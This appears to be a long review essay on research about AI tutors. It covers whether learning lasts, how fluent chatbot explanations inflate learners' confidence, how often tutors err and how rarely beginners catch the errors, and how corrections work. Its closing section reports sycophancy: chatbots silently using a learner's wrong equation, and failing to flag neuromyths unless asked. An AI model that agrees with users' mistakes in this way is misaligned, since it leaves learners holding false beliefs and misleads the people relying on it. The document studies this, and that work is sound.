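Few of these trials tested whether learning lasted. Students took the Harvard and GRE tests right after the lesson, and Eedi's pupils reached the next topic after no fixed delay. The Taipei exam was a better test of retention because it came at the end of a five-month course, so pupils probably had to remember material from months earlier. But none of the trials reports a test months after the tutoring stopped. An immediate lead can reverse within a week, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments.

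In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues report on an experiment with maths practice that included a test a week later. They found the most encouraging results when AI help was part of a programme that required students to master each step. Even these gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material that students had already practised.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), AI Hub for Education's November update of the review by Fesler and colleagues, counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies examined tools for students in American schools; the first review had found no such studies there. Meltzer's *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (2026) describes the benefits for students so far as limited.

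Average scores are also a poor measure of false beliefs. Ben could raise his mark on other topics and still get every gate question wrong. StudentBench counted blank answers as wrong, as the real GRE does, so a student who left a question blank before tutoring and answered it wrongly with complete certainty afterwards would show no change.

Each wrong option in Eedi's questions points to a misconception, so researchers could check whether pupils who miss a later question choose the option that matches their original mistake. The first trial reported only whether answers were right. In the second, one correct answer to a similar question will count as a sign that the misconception has gone, although a pupil who guesses has a one in four chance of being right.

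The second Eedi trial will also measure pupils' self-efficacy, their general belief that they can do maths, but none of these trials reports measuring how sure students were of each answer. A tutor that raised scores by a few points would have counted as a success in all of them, even if it left students as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

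## How AI explanations affect learners' confidence

Learners decide whether to ask another question, check an answer or close the chat based largely on how well they think they understand. They can't observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it from cues. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) lists cues from earlier research, including how smoothly a text reads, how much the reader already knew and how easily the information comes to mind. Such cues can mislead, because a well-written explanation reads smoothly whether or not the learner learns from it.

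### When learning feels easy

Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed people words in large and small type. People expected to remember more of the large words, which were easier to read, but the size made little difference to what they remembered.

Seeing the answer can also mislead people. People who study the words "cheese" and "cheddar" together find the link obvious and may forget that "cheese" alone brings many other words to mind. Koriat and Bjork (2005) found that people greatly overestimated how well they would remember pairs like this. The fence problem could have the same effect. Subtracting 10 feet for the gate looks like the only sensible step when 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 is on the screen, but a student starting from a blank page may still subtract a whole side.

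Students can also misjudge how much a whole lesson has taught them. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared two kinds of physics class at Harvard. In one, an experienced lecturer gave a polished explanation and solved the problems. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor went through the solutions. The researchers assigned students to a class at random and swapped the groups for a second topic. Students scored 0.46 SD higher on a test after the group-work class, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that a fluent lecture makes students feel they have followed everything, while they take the effort of solving problems as a sign that they aren't learning.

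A chatbot's full explanation is more like the lecture. The English pupils who rated a chatbot more helpful than taking notes, and then remembered less, may have made the same mistake. Researchers who test AI tutors can also be misled if they rely on what students tell them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten recent papers that tested educational language-model systems on real students. Nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned.

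### Feeling able to explain something

Most people think they know how a zipper works until somebody asks them to explain it. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, explain in writing, step by step, how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this false sense of understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

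The illusion was much weaker for simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. People can easily tell whether they know a capital, because the name either comes to mind or doesn't. With a mechanism, they may recognise the parts and know what it is for, and mistake this for knowing how it works.

Looking things up seems to add to people's illusion of understanding. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) report nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations*. Typically, some people searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and others didn't. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those subjects. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

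The effect has held up in later work. In four experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Experiments on web searches can't show whether a chatbot would produce a smaller or larger effect. It might be smaller because users don't have to hunt through web pages, or larger because the answer responds to their own question in their own terms.

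### After a little experience

Complete beginners are often aware that they know nothing about a subject. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) followed people as they learned to diagnose imaginary zombie diseases. Participants diagnosed a series of patients from their symptoms, each time rating their confidence before finding out whether they were right. At first they were about as accurate as they thought they were, but after a few patients their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning called this the beginner's bubble.

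Their explanation is that people build a theory from very few cases. The symptoms in these experiments were unreliable signs of disease, so an early theory was likely to be partly wrong. But it fitted the patients that participants had seen so far, and it felt like knowledge. Someone who has solved three problems about yards along a river has a similar reason to trust the rule "leave out a side".

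Participants in these experiments became overconfident even though they got feedback on every case, which a student who copies a chatbot's equations doesn't get.

The beginner's bubble differs from the better-known Dunning-Kruger effect, which compares people of different ability at a single point in time. Kruger and Dunning (1999) found that people in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, which Kobler and colleagues note is an overestimate of about 50 points. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes.

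But part of the pattern would appear even if weak and strong performers had exactly the same insight into themselves. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability. The bottom quarter's true average is the 12.5th percentile and the top quarter's is the 87.5th, so the errors would be

$$65 - 12.5 = +52.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 65 - 87.5 = -22.5$$

In this example, the weakest people greatly overestimate themselves and the strongest underestimate themselves, even though nobody has any insight into their own ability. Luck exaggerates the pattern further, because some people land in the bottom quarter after a bad day and are right to think they are better than their score.

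Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains after allowing for this. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found almost no effect using better-suited statistical methods on intelligence-test results from 929 people. Jansen and colleagues, whose studies each included more than 3,000 people, still found that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence for the beginner's bubble, because Sanchez and Dunning tracked the same people over time instead of sorting them by score.

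### Confidence in the answer, the AI and oneself

A student who has copied a chatbot's equation for a word problem about a fence might be sure that the homework is correct, that the chatbot is good at algebra, or that they could solve the next problem alone. The student could easily be right about the homework and wrong about the next problem. Studies of AI and confidence often measure only one of these beliefs, and their headlines don't always make clear which one.

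In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each one. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem. They estimated several scores before they began and again at the end.

| Score out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
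|---|---|---|---|
| Participant using ChatGPT | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (earlier sample) |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

In a study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people working unaided solved an average of 9.45 problems. People who used ChatGPT on the same problems solved more, but they overestimated how many they had solved by about three and a half. They were also nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, averaging 77 when wrong and 82 when right on a scale from 0 to 100.

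Misplaced trust in ChatGPT could account for most of the error in people's estimates of their own scores. The table suggests that using ChatGPT didn't make them feel cleverer, since their estimates of what they could have done alone stayed at about 11.6. Their rating of ChatGPT, however, rose by more than a point after they worked with it, and they then overrated it by about four points. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes most users as sending a single message per question and accepting the reply. People who mostly hand in ChatGPT's answers will overestimate their own score if they overestimate ChatGPT's.

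*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments. The first had no group working without AI at the same time. The researchers then ran a second with 452 people, half of whom had no AI. Everyone could earn extra money for judging their performance accurately, but AI users still overestimated their scores.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

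Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among ChatGPT users. Low scorers still overestimated themselves more than high scorers did, but a statistical model could explain this by a bias that everyone shared. Nearly half of the participants got 14 or 15 problems right, probably because so many had taken the same answers from ChatGPT. With scores so close together, there was little difference in skill for participants to misjudge.

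### Four ways to use a chatbot

The people in that study were trying to get answers right and had no reason to learn anything. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked students to learn with an AI and then compared how well they thought they understood with how well they did. They recruited 85 people, mostly current students, and randomly gave each of them one of four chatbots. The standard one simply answered questions. The other three were modes of a system called Deep3:

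- In the future-self mode, the chatbot explained something, asked the student to explain it back in their own words, and corrected any misunderstanding.
- In the contrast mode, it offered counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives, which students could respond to or ignore.
- In the guided-hints mode, it held back the solution and prompted the student to find the next step.

Each student spent 6 to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and wrote an answer, which a researcher graded.

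Students with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but they averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the graded concept answer and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle, the lowest scores of the four groups on both tasks. Students in the future-self mode rated their understanding lowest, at 4.32, but had the highest average concept score, 2.36 out of 3.

| Deep3 mode | Concept: gain over standard chatbot | Puzzle: gain over standard chatbot |
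|---|---|---|
| Future-self | 0.74 SD (p = 0.07) | 0.70 SD (p = 0.10) |
| Contrast | 0.32 SD (p = 0.97) | 0.74 SD (p = 0.08) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 SD (p = 0.25) | 1.14 SD (p = 0.002) |

Only the gain from guided hints on the puzzle was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about 21 people in each group, the study could have been too small to detect sizeable benefits from the other modes, and the 1.14 SD estimate is probably too high.

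Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining things back produced the best match between felt and actual understanding. The group that did better gave itself lower ratings, which fits both that conclusion and Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people lower their ratings once they have to explain something. But the researchers go too far in calling this an "underconfidence effect", since 4.32 out of 5 is still a high rating. The 0.33-point difference in ratings could also be due to chance. It isn't clear that anyone tested it, because the paper's statistics for felt understanding are almost identical to those for the graded answers and seem to describe the grades.

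The four chatbots differed in format as well as teaching method. The standard one gave a single comprehensive answer, while the Deep3 modes kept to a paragraph or two and included buttons for summaries and quizzes. One student found the standard chatbot's answers had "too many details". Shorter replies might therefore explain some of the gains, as they might have in Ai and colleagues' circuit experiment.

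### Rereading compared with AI study guides

Klopukh's experiment, for a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, had more participants and a better measure of confidence. In it, 273 undergraduates read six passages of about 900 words on scientific topics. For each passage, they predicted their percentage score on a multiple-choice test, spent another five minutes on the passage, and predicted again. During those five minutes, one group reread the passage, another had the passage beside a study guide written by ChatGPT, and the last had the same guide with 20 blanks to fill in from lists of options. Everyone took the test at the end.

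| Second five minutes | Overconfidence after first reading | Overconfidence after studying |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| ChatGPT guide | 8 points | 15 points |
| ChatGPT guide with blanks | 6 points | 6 points |

The three groups got similar test scores, so the guides didn't help students learn more than rereading did. But students enjoyed both kinds of guide more than rereading, and liked the one without blanks best.

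Students who only read, with or without the guide, raised their predictions by 6 or 7 points after the second five minutes. They had probably learned something in that time, but their predictions were already too high. Students who filled in blanks didn't raise theirs. Choosing a word probably gave them a better cue to what they knew, because a student who hesitates over a blank finds out that they don't know the answer, which they may not notice when reading the completed sentence.

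The ordinary ChatGPT guide didn't make students reliably more overconfident than rereading did. Fluent text may inflate confidence about as much whether a person or an AI wrote it. Nobody chatted with an AI in this experiment, so it can't show how a conversation would affect confidence. Klopukh had also corrected the guides beforehand, so the experiment didn't test uncorrected ones.

### Users who underestimated themselves

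In a four-week statistics course in Tehran, students who used AI freely tended to underrate their understanding. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, compared students who practised without AI, students who could use a chatbot however they liked, and students trained to ask the same chatbot for reasoning and hints. All three groups took quizzes without AI, then a final exam two weeks after the last quiz. Students also rated their understanding from 1 to 10. To compare these ratings with exam scores, the researchers multiplied each rating by 10 and subtracted the student's exam score.

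| Practice | Final exam | Self-rating minus exam score | Correlation of ratings with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.0 | +7.7 | 0.75 |
| Unrestricted AI | 56.2 | -8.3 | 0.25 |
| Guided AI | 70.4 | +4.0 | 0.90 |

Students with unrestricted AI did as well on the exam as those with no AI, but rated their understanding about 16 points lower. Perhaps they knew how much of the practice the chatbot had done for them. The Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary ChatGPT showed no sign of knowing this.

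The unrestricted users underrated themselves on average, but their ratings were only weakly related to their exam scores, so some may have been much too confident and others much too modest. The guided group's ratings predicted exam scores far better.

The study can't support much more than that, because only 37 students remained in the analysis and the researchers hadn't assigned them to groups at random. They also moved four students between the two AI groups according to how they had actually used the chatbot, so students who habitually ask good questions ended up in the guided group whether or not the training had taught them to. The differences between groups mean more than whether a figure is above or below zero, because a self-rating of 6 out of 10 isn't a prediction of 60% on an exam.

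People also underestimated themselves in a much larger experiment. For *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions and then take a six-question test without AI. Those who had practised without AI underestimated their score by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The difference between groups wasn't statistically significant.

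Test difficulty probably explains part of the contrast with the law school problems. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, as Moore and Healy (2008) argued in *The trouble with overconfidence*. Most adults have seen fractions before. A finding that AI users are overconfident therefore means little without a comparison group that took the same test after learning another way. The studies here that had such a group don't consistently find that AI help makes people overestimate what they can do alone.

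They leave open whether AI users hold particular false beliefs more firmly, because average overconfidence can hide those.

### Trusting a fluent explanation

There is stronger evidence that fluent explanations increase people's trust in the AI than that they increase people's confidence in their own understanding. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, which Koch reviews, longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suspects that people also take a long, fluent explanation as a sign of their own understanding. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not test it.

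Explanations can also help people judge what they know and decide what to delegate. Von Zahn and colleagues found that people improved at both when an explanation made clear how the AI's reasoning differed from their own.

Self-confidence can reduce trust in the AI. In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. A beginner who is sure that a gate removes a side might likewise dismiss a correct explanation.

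In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, people became more confident in their own judgements when they worked with an AI that expressed high confidence, and they stayed more confident after they stopped using it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

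## How an AI tutor's errors become a learner's beliefs

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot about the daycare fence and gets x + 2y = 500, with a clear explanation that the gate takes the place of one side. This wrong answer becomes a misconception if the beginner misses the mistake, accepts the explanation and keeps using the rule, and if no teacher, test or later reply corrects it.

*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student who was at risk of believing a chatbot's error. The exercise included faulty code, but after several failed attempts at a solution, the chatbot replied that the code had no fault, which would mean that the exercise had no solution. A student who believes such a reply learns something false about the code and may decide that the exercise is flawed. Programmers can at least run code to see whether it works, whereas a wrong equation for a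 fencing problem causes no trouble until a teacher marks it or somebody buys the fencing.

### How often the tutor is wrong

Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave algebra and statistics questions to ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5. Its worked solutions failed quality checks on 32% of the problems. The researchers then asked each question ten times and kept the most common answer, which cut failures to nearly zero in algebra and 13% in statistics.

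The researchers also gave ChatGPT's solutions to learners as hints, and those learners improved more than others who got no help. But the researchers had removed the wrong answers first, as Barshay reported, so the experiment doesn't show how the errors would have affected learners.

A year later, LearnLM's error rate was far lower, at 0.1%. The five errors listed in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* might have confused a pupil, but none taught a false rule of mathematics. Two drafts misquoted the option a pupil had chosen, and another misquoted a pupil's answer about a common factor. One asked for three numbers when there were two, and one contained the Chinese word for "triangle".

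LearnLM had the answer and the likely misconception in advance, and similar information helps other models too. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made the fewest factual errors when it was given the correct solution and told whether the student was right.

Chatbots in everyday use get things wrong more often. *EduWild* (Ziqi Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots that college teachers had set up by writing instructions in ordinary English. The researchers used an AI judge to label 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and their intended users, mostly students. The judge found incorrect content in 10.1% of them.

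This figure counts conversations, while LearnLM's counts messages. The typical conversation had seven messages, of which the chatbot wrote about half. If every reply had the same independent chance of containing an error, the rate per reply would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.101)^{1/3.5} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. That is only a rough figure, since conversations varied in length, five chatbots accounted for more than half of them, and an AI judge can miss errors itself. In a separate test with 200 college students, Liu and colleagues added instructions that included one to check reasoning against the available evidence. Incorrect content appeared in 2.1% of those conversations, compared with 10.3% without the additions.

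Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed GPT-5.1 screenshots of multiple-choice physics questions 100 times each. It answered correctly 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. A student today would probably see higher accuracy, because the model is about a year old and the test allowed it to reply only with a letter.

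The pattern of GPT-5.1's mistakes matters more for a beginner. On two of the mechanics questions, it picked the same wrong answer all 100 times. Asking ten times and keeping the most common answer can't catch an error like that. A student who asks again to be safe will get the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

An AI tutor's average error rate can also understate how often beginners get wrong feedback. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (2026) compares seven language models that gave feedback on students' logic exercises. The models were almost always right about the best steps, but they too often approved incorrect ones. Beginners take more incorrect steps than experts, so they probably get more of these mistaken approvals.

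### Why beginners miss the mistake

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Tiffany Li, Song and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's replies to find out how learners respond to them. (A different Li led the experiment on AI confidence.) According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adults worked through practice problems in introductory statistics and could question the chatbot at any time. Some of its replies contained a specific false statement about the topic.

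The learners could check the tutor's replies against an online textbook or the web. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports. Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for a control group that saw no errors.

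The gap of about 35 points is very large, but some of it may have other causes. Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The scores also come from practice with the chatbot still available, so they measure performance more directly than lasting learning. And a learner can notice an error without reporting it, though the bonus makes that less likely. Still, if most people had recognized the false statements, their scores wouldn't have fallen so far.

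Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and that habit works badly for a beginner. For example, someone who understands gates will see that the wrong equation x + 2y = 500 conflicts with what they know, and will look it up. Someone who has never thought about gates will see no conflict. Someone who already believes that a gate removes a side will find that the equation agrees with them, and would be suspicious of the correct one instead.

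Other learners didn't check because they thought the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. People who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly. In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also blame cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains, and they have started to look at remedies. A beginner overloaded by trying to follow an explanation has little working memory left to ask whether it is true.

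The errors didn't affect everyone equally. People who had used chatbots less and non-native English speakers reported fewer errors. Practice scores fell furthest among people who knew less about statistics to begin with, and among women. Li told Stevens News that these groups might need different kinds of support, depending on why they struggle.

Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability, so a chatbot's error doesn't always make a learner more confident. Perhaps people who followed wrong advice found the next problems baffling and blamed themselves. If so, they could end up with a false belief about statistics and also think they are bad at it.

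### When students are asked to look for errors

Students can do much better than 15%. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked them to judge each one without using AI. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time, but they also rejected 21% of the correct ones, so some of their success came from general suspicion.

These students had several advantages over the statistics learners. They had taken, or were taking, at least one of the relevant courses. Their instructions were to look for mistakes, and they had no other task at the time. Half of the solutions were wrong, so suspicion was often justified. We can't tell from the two studies which of these advantages mattered most, but together they suggest that a high score on an error-spotting test is a poor guide to how many errors the same person would catch while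 doing homework.

In this group, students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of -0.36). That seems to contradict the finding that people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. One possible explanation is that experience teaches people where chatbots go wrong, but heavy use makes them accept answers out of habit. The study had only 38 students and four questions, so the correlation could easily change in a larger one.

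### Learning from feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) report an apparently opposite result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who all did twelve maths problems in an online tutoring system. One group got accurate AI-written feedback, one got feedback with errors half the time, one got feedback with errors every time, and one got no feedback.

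Learners who received accurate feedback gained more between the pretest and post-test than those who received none, but so did learners whose feedback contained errors every time.

Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. The other measurements fit this explanation. Learners judged the feedback less accurate the more errors it contained, and those who got only erroneous feedback were more confused and spent longer on the task than those who got none. An absurd hint may well prompt a learner to go back and solve the problem properly. But the researchers didn't randomise the extra time separately, so it might have helped just as much without the errors.

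The test may also have inflated the result. The pretest and post-test used identical questions, so learners could think about them in between and didn't have to apply an idea to a new problem. The group without feedback also saw the same questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why it gained less. But repeated questions could have added to the effect of extra time, since learners who spend longer on a topic have more chance to work out the questions they missed.

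A wrong hint can also contain a lot that is right. For example, feedback might correctly set up 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 but then make an arithmetic slip and give y as 165 feet instead of 155 when x is 100. The learner still sees how to account for a gate. Feedback that sets up x + 2y = 500 and solves it flawlessly is much more dangerous, because it teaches the wrong setup. Steinbach and colleagues call for research that separates types of error and follows learners for longer.

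The paper's summary of the experiment is inconsistent about whether learners found the erroneous feedback more or less useful, so it is best to draw no conclusion on that point. It is clearer that the group whose feedback contained errors half the time made no significant gain. With about 60 people per group, that might be chance. It is also what you'd expect if feedback that is always wrong puts people on guard, while feedback that is sometimes wrong leaves them unsure what to believe.

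This experiment therefore doesn't cancel out the results from the statistics chatbot. Beginners have much less reason to doubt a tutor that is nearly always right than one that is always wrong. The benefit of deliberately flawed examples is also weak support for letting a tutor make mistakes. It averages only 0.14 SD, and learners in those lessons usually know that they are looking for an error.

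Telling learners that a tutor can be wrong may change how they use it. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) report giving this warning to some of 252 pupils in Tokyo. Those pupils asked for more hints than the others but made about as many mistakes. The tutor made no errors, so the researchers couldn't test whether the warning would help pupils catch them.

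### How many false beliefs?

A simple calculation shows how many false beliefs a learner might pick up from a chatbot:

$$\text{false beliefs} = \text{answers} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{detection}) \times \text{adoption}$$

Detection is the share of errors that the learner notices, and adoption is the share of unnoticed errors that the learner goes on to use. The reporting rate of 15% gives a rough value for detection. Nobody seems to have measured adoption directly, but the practice scores allow a guess. Taking the middle of each range, accuracy fell from 63% to 27.5%, so the errors cost learners about 56% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. If the errors did no harm to the people who reported them, the whole loss came from the other 85%:

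$$\text{adoption} \approx \frac{1 - 27.5/63}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.66$$

This assumes that the groups were otherwise alike and that every extra wrong answer came from believing the chatbot. Some people may just have been confused, in which case two-thirds is too high.

Now assume that a learner asks 200 questions over a term, and that the chatbot gets either 10% or 1% of them wrong.

| | 10% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
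|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 200 (assumed) | 20 | 2 |
| Unnoticed, at 15% detection | 17 | 1.7 |
| Adopted, at two-thirds | about 11 | about 1 |

So the learner would adopt about eleven false claims at the higher error rate and one at the lower. The learner would forget some of these, and a teacher would correct others. If half disappeared by the end of the term, about five or six would remain at the higher rate.

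Counting errors this way also treats them all as equally serious. A false rule about gates affects every gate problem the learner meets, whereas a wrong date in a history answer affects only that one fact. If a chatbot makes the same mistake each time a topic comes up, as GPT-5.1 did on some physics questions, ten wrong answers may produce only one false belief, but the learner will have seen it confirmed nine times.

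### Rarer errors and less checking

The calculation used the same detection rate in both columns, but learners may check less when errors are rare. This could happen as it does in visual search, where people who rarely find a target get quicker to decide that nothing is there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

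Checking an explanation is a different task from searching for a tool, and the searchers at least knew what a tool looked like. But the incentives are similar. Looking things up takes time, and a learner who has checked fifty answers and found them all correct has good reason to stop checking.

The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, isn't reassured by falling error rates. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), he compares the problem to an iceberg that is mostly under water. If developers mainly remove the obvious mistakes, people will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

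For most beginners, rarer errors would probably not produce more false beliefs than common ones, even if learners checked less as a result. A learner who catches only 15% of errors prevents few false beliefs by checking. If this learner stopped checking when the error rate fell to 1%, the estimate would rise from 1.1 false beliefs to 1.3, still far below the eleven estimated at the higher error rate.

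A learner who checks well, however, could gain nothing from a much more accurate chatbot if they then stopped checking. Suppose a learner caught 92% of errors, as the engineering students did. At an error rate of 10%, they would adopt about one false claim in 200 answers. If the error rate fell to 1% and they stopped checking, they would adopt 1.3 in the same number of answers. A tenfold fall in errors can increase the number of false claims a learner adopts only if the learner used to catch more than 90% of errors.

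More accurate tutors should leave beginners with fewer false beliefs, but those that remain may be harder to correct. A learner who has received 99 correct answers has good reason to believe the hundredth. If that answer is wrong, nothing distinguishes it from the others, and the learner may defend it just as confidently.

### When a correction comes later

In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people correct errors they were confident in more often than errors they were unsure of, although confident errors might seem harder to correct. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked students questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and showed them the right answer when they were wrong. On a later test, the students had corrected more of the errors they had been sure of than of those they had doubted. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect.

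Surprise is one likely cause. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pay attention when they read "Canberra". In a 2006 follow-up, Butterfield and Metcalfe played faint tones while students read the corrections. The students missed more tones when the correction followed a confident error, which suggests that the correction had taken up their attention.

Another likely cause is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well. They may have heard of Canberra before, and they have other knowledge of Australia to connect it with. We should therefore be cautious about applying the effect to beginners. A learner who is sure of something only because a chatbot explained it fluently may be just as surprised to be corrected, but has less knowledge to connect the right answer with. No experiment described here has tested corrections to beliefs formed this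 way.

Learners can repeat a confident error even after it has been corrected. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found that after a week, people still remembered corrections to confident errors better than corrections to less confident ones. But when they had forgotten a correction, they were more likely to return to their original answer if they had been sure of it. A learner who is told once about the missing side may therefore get the next gate problem right but leave the side out again in the exam.

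A learner usually needs more than the right answer to replace a false rule. A refutation text states the misconception, says it is wrong and explains why. For the fence problem, it might read: "You may think a gate removes a whole side. It doesn't. If the side is 100 feet long and the gate is 10 feet wide, the other 90 feet still need a fence." An ordinary explanation might contain only the last sentence, and a reader who believes the false rule could read it without noticing that it conflicts with the rule.

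Schroeder and Kucera (2022) pooled 44 comparisons, with 3,869 participants, and found that people learned an average of 0.41 SD more from refutation texts than from other texts. The usual explanation is that readers have the misconception and the correction in mind at once and so notice the conflict.

Someone writing a text to correct a misconception has to know what the reader believes. Teachers know the common misconceptions in their subjects, and each wrong answer option on the Eedi site corresponds to one. A chatbot's error may be stranger than any of these, and a learner who never noticed it can't report it. To find the misconception, someone would have to see the learner's own reasoning, which is hard if the learner hands in answers that the chatbot wrote.

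Even after people accept a correction, the false claim can go on affecting how they think, which is called the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders stored in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when asked, for example, why there had been so much smoke. The effect was weaker when the correction came with another cause for the fire, such as arson.

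This is compatible with the hypercorrection effect, because people in the quiz experiments had to recall one right answer, whereas readers of the fire reports had to revise everything they had inferred from a false statement. A learner could recall the right answer without revising what they had inferred from the wrong one. For example, they might know that x + 2y = 500 was wrong and still use y = 200, which they got from it, to work out the area of the yard.

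Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 experiments on whether false claims keep influencing people after being corrected. On average, corrections removed most but not all of a false claim's effect. They worked less well when the claim had come from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, and when the correction came after a delay. A chatbot's error can easily meet all three conditions, since beginners tend to trust the source, may get the same wrong answer whenever they ask, and often aren't corrected until a teacher returns their work.

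Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, so a tutor that finds its own mistake mid-conversation may be well placed to correct it. But "sorry, that was wrong" gives the learner nothing to replace the false rule, just as an empty closet leaves the fire unexplained. The tutor would do better to explain what the gate actually changes and then have the learner redo every answer that depended on the old equation.

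## When the assistant agrees with a learner's mistake

A chatbot can also leave a learner's existing false belief uncorrected. Suppose a beginner types, "The gate takes out one side, so the equation is x + 2y = 500. What is y if x is 100?"

The chatbot could subtract 100 from 500, halve the result and reply that y = 200. This answers the question with correct arithmetic. But it uses the equation without comment, so the learner keeps the false belief and now has some reason to think the chatbot agrees with it.

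A better reply would start with the equation: "The gate takes out only 10 feet of that side, so the other 90 feet still need a fence. The equation should be 2x + 2y - 10 = 500, which makes y 155 feet."

A model that solves the original fence problem correctly can still give the first reply, because the learner asked it to find y, not to check the equation. This is a subtle form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

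### Right when asked directly

In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested three free chatbots on myths about the brain, such as the idea that pupils learn better in their preferred "learning style". When the researchers asked directly whether each myth was true, the chatbots were wrong 26% to 27% of the time, while teachers in earlier studies mostly got 40% to 60% wrong. When they built the same myths into questions a teacher might ask, such as a request for ideas for "visual learners", the chatbots failed to point out the myth in 51% to 66% of their replies.

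Asking for scientific evidence helped only a little. When the researchers also asked the chatbots to correct unsupported assumptions, the failure rate fell to between 14% and 24%. The models could evidently recognise many of these myths, but often didn't point them out unless asked.

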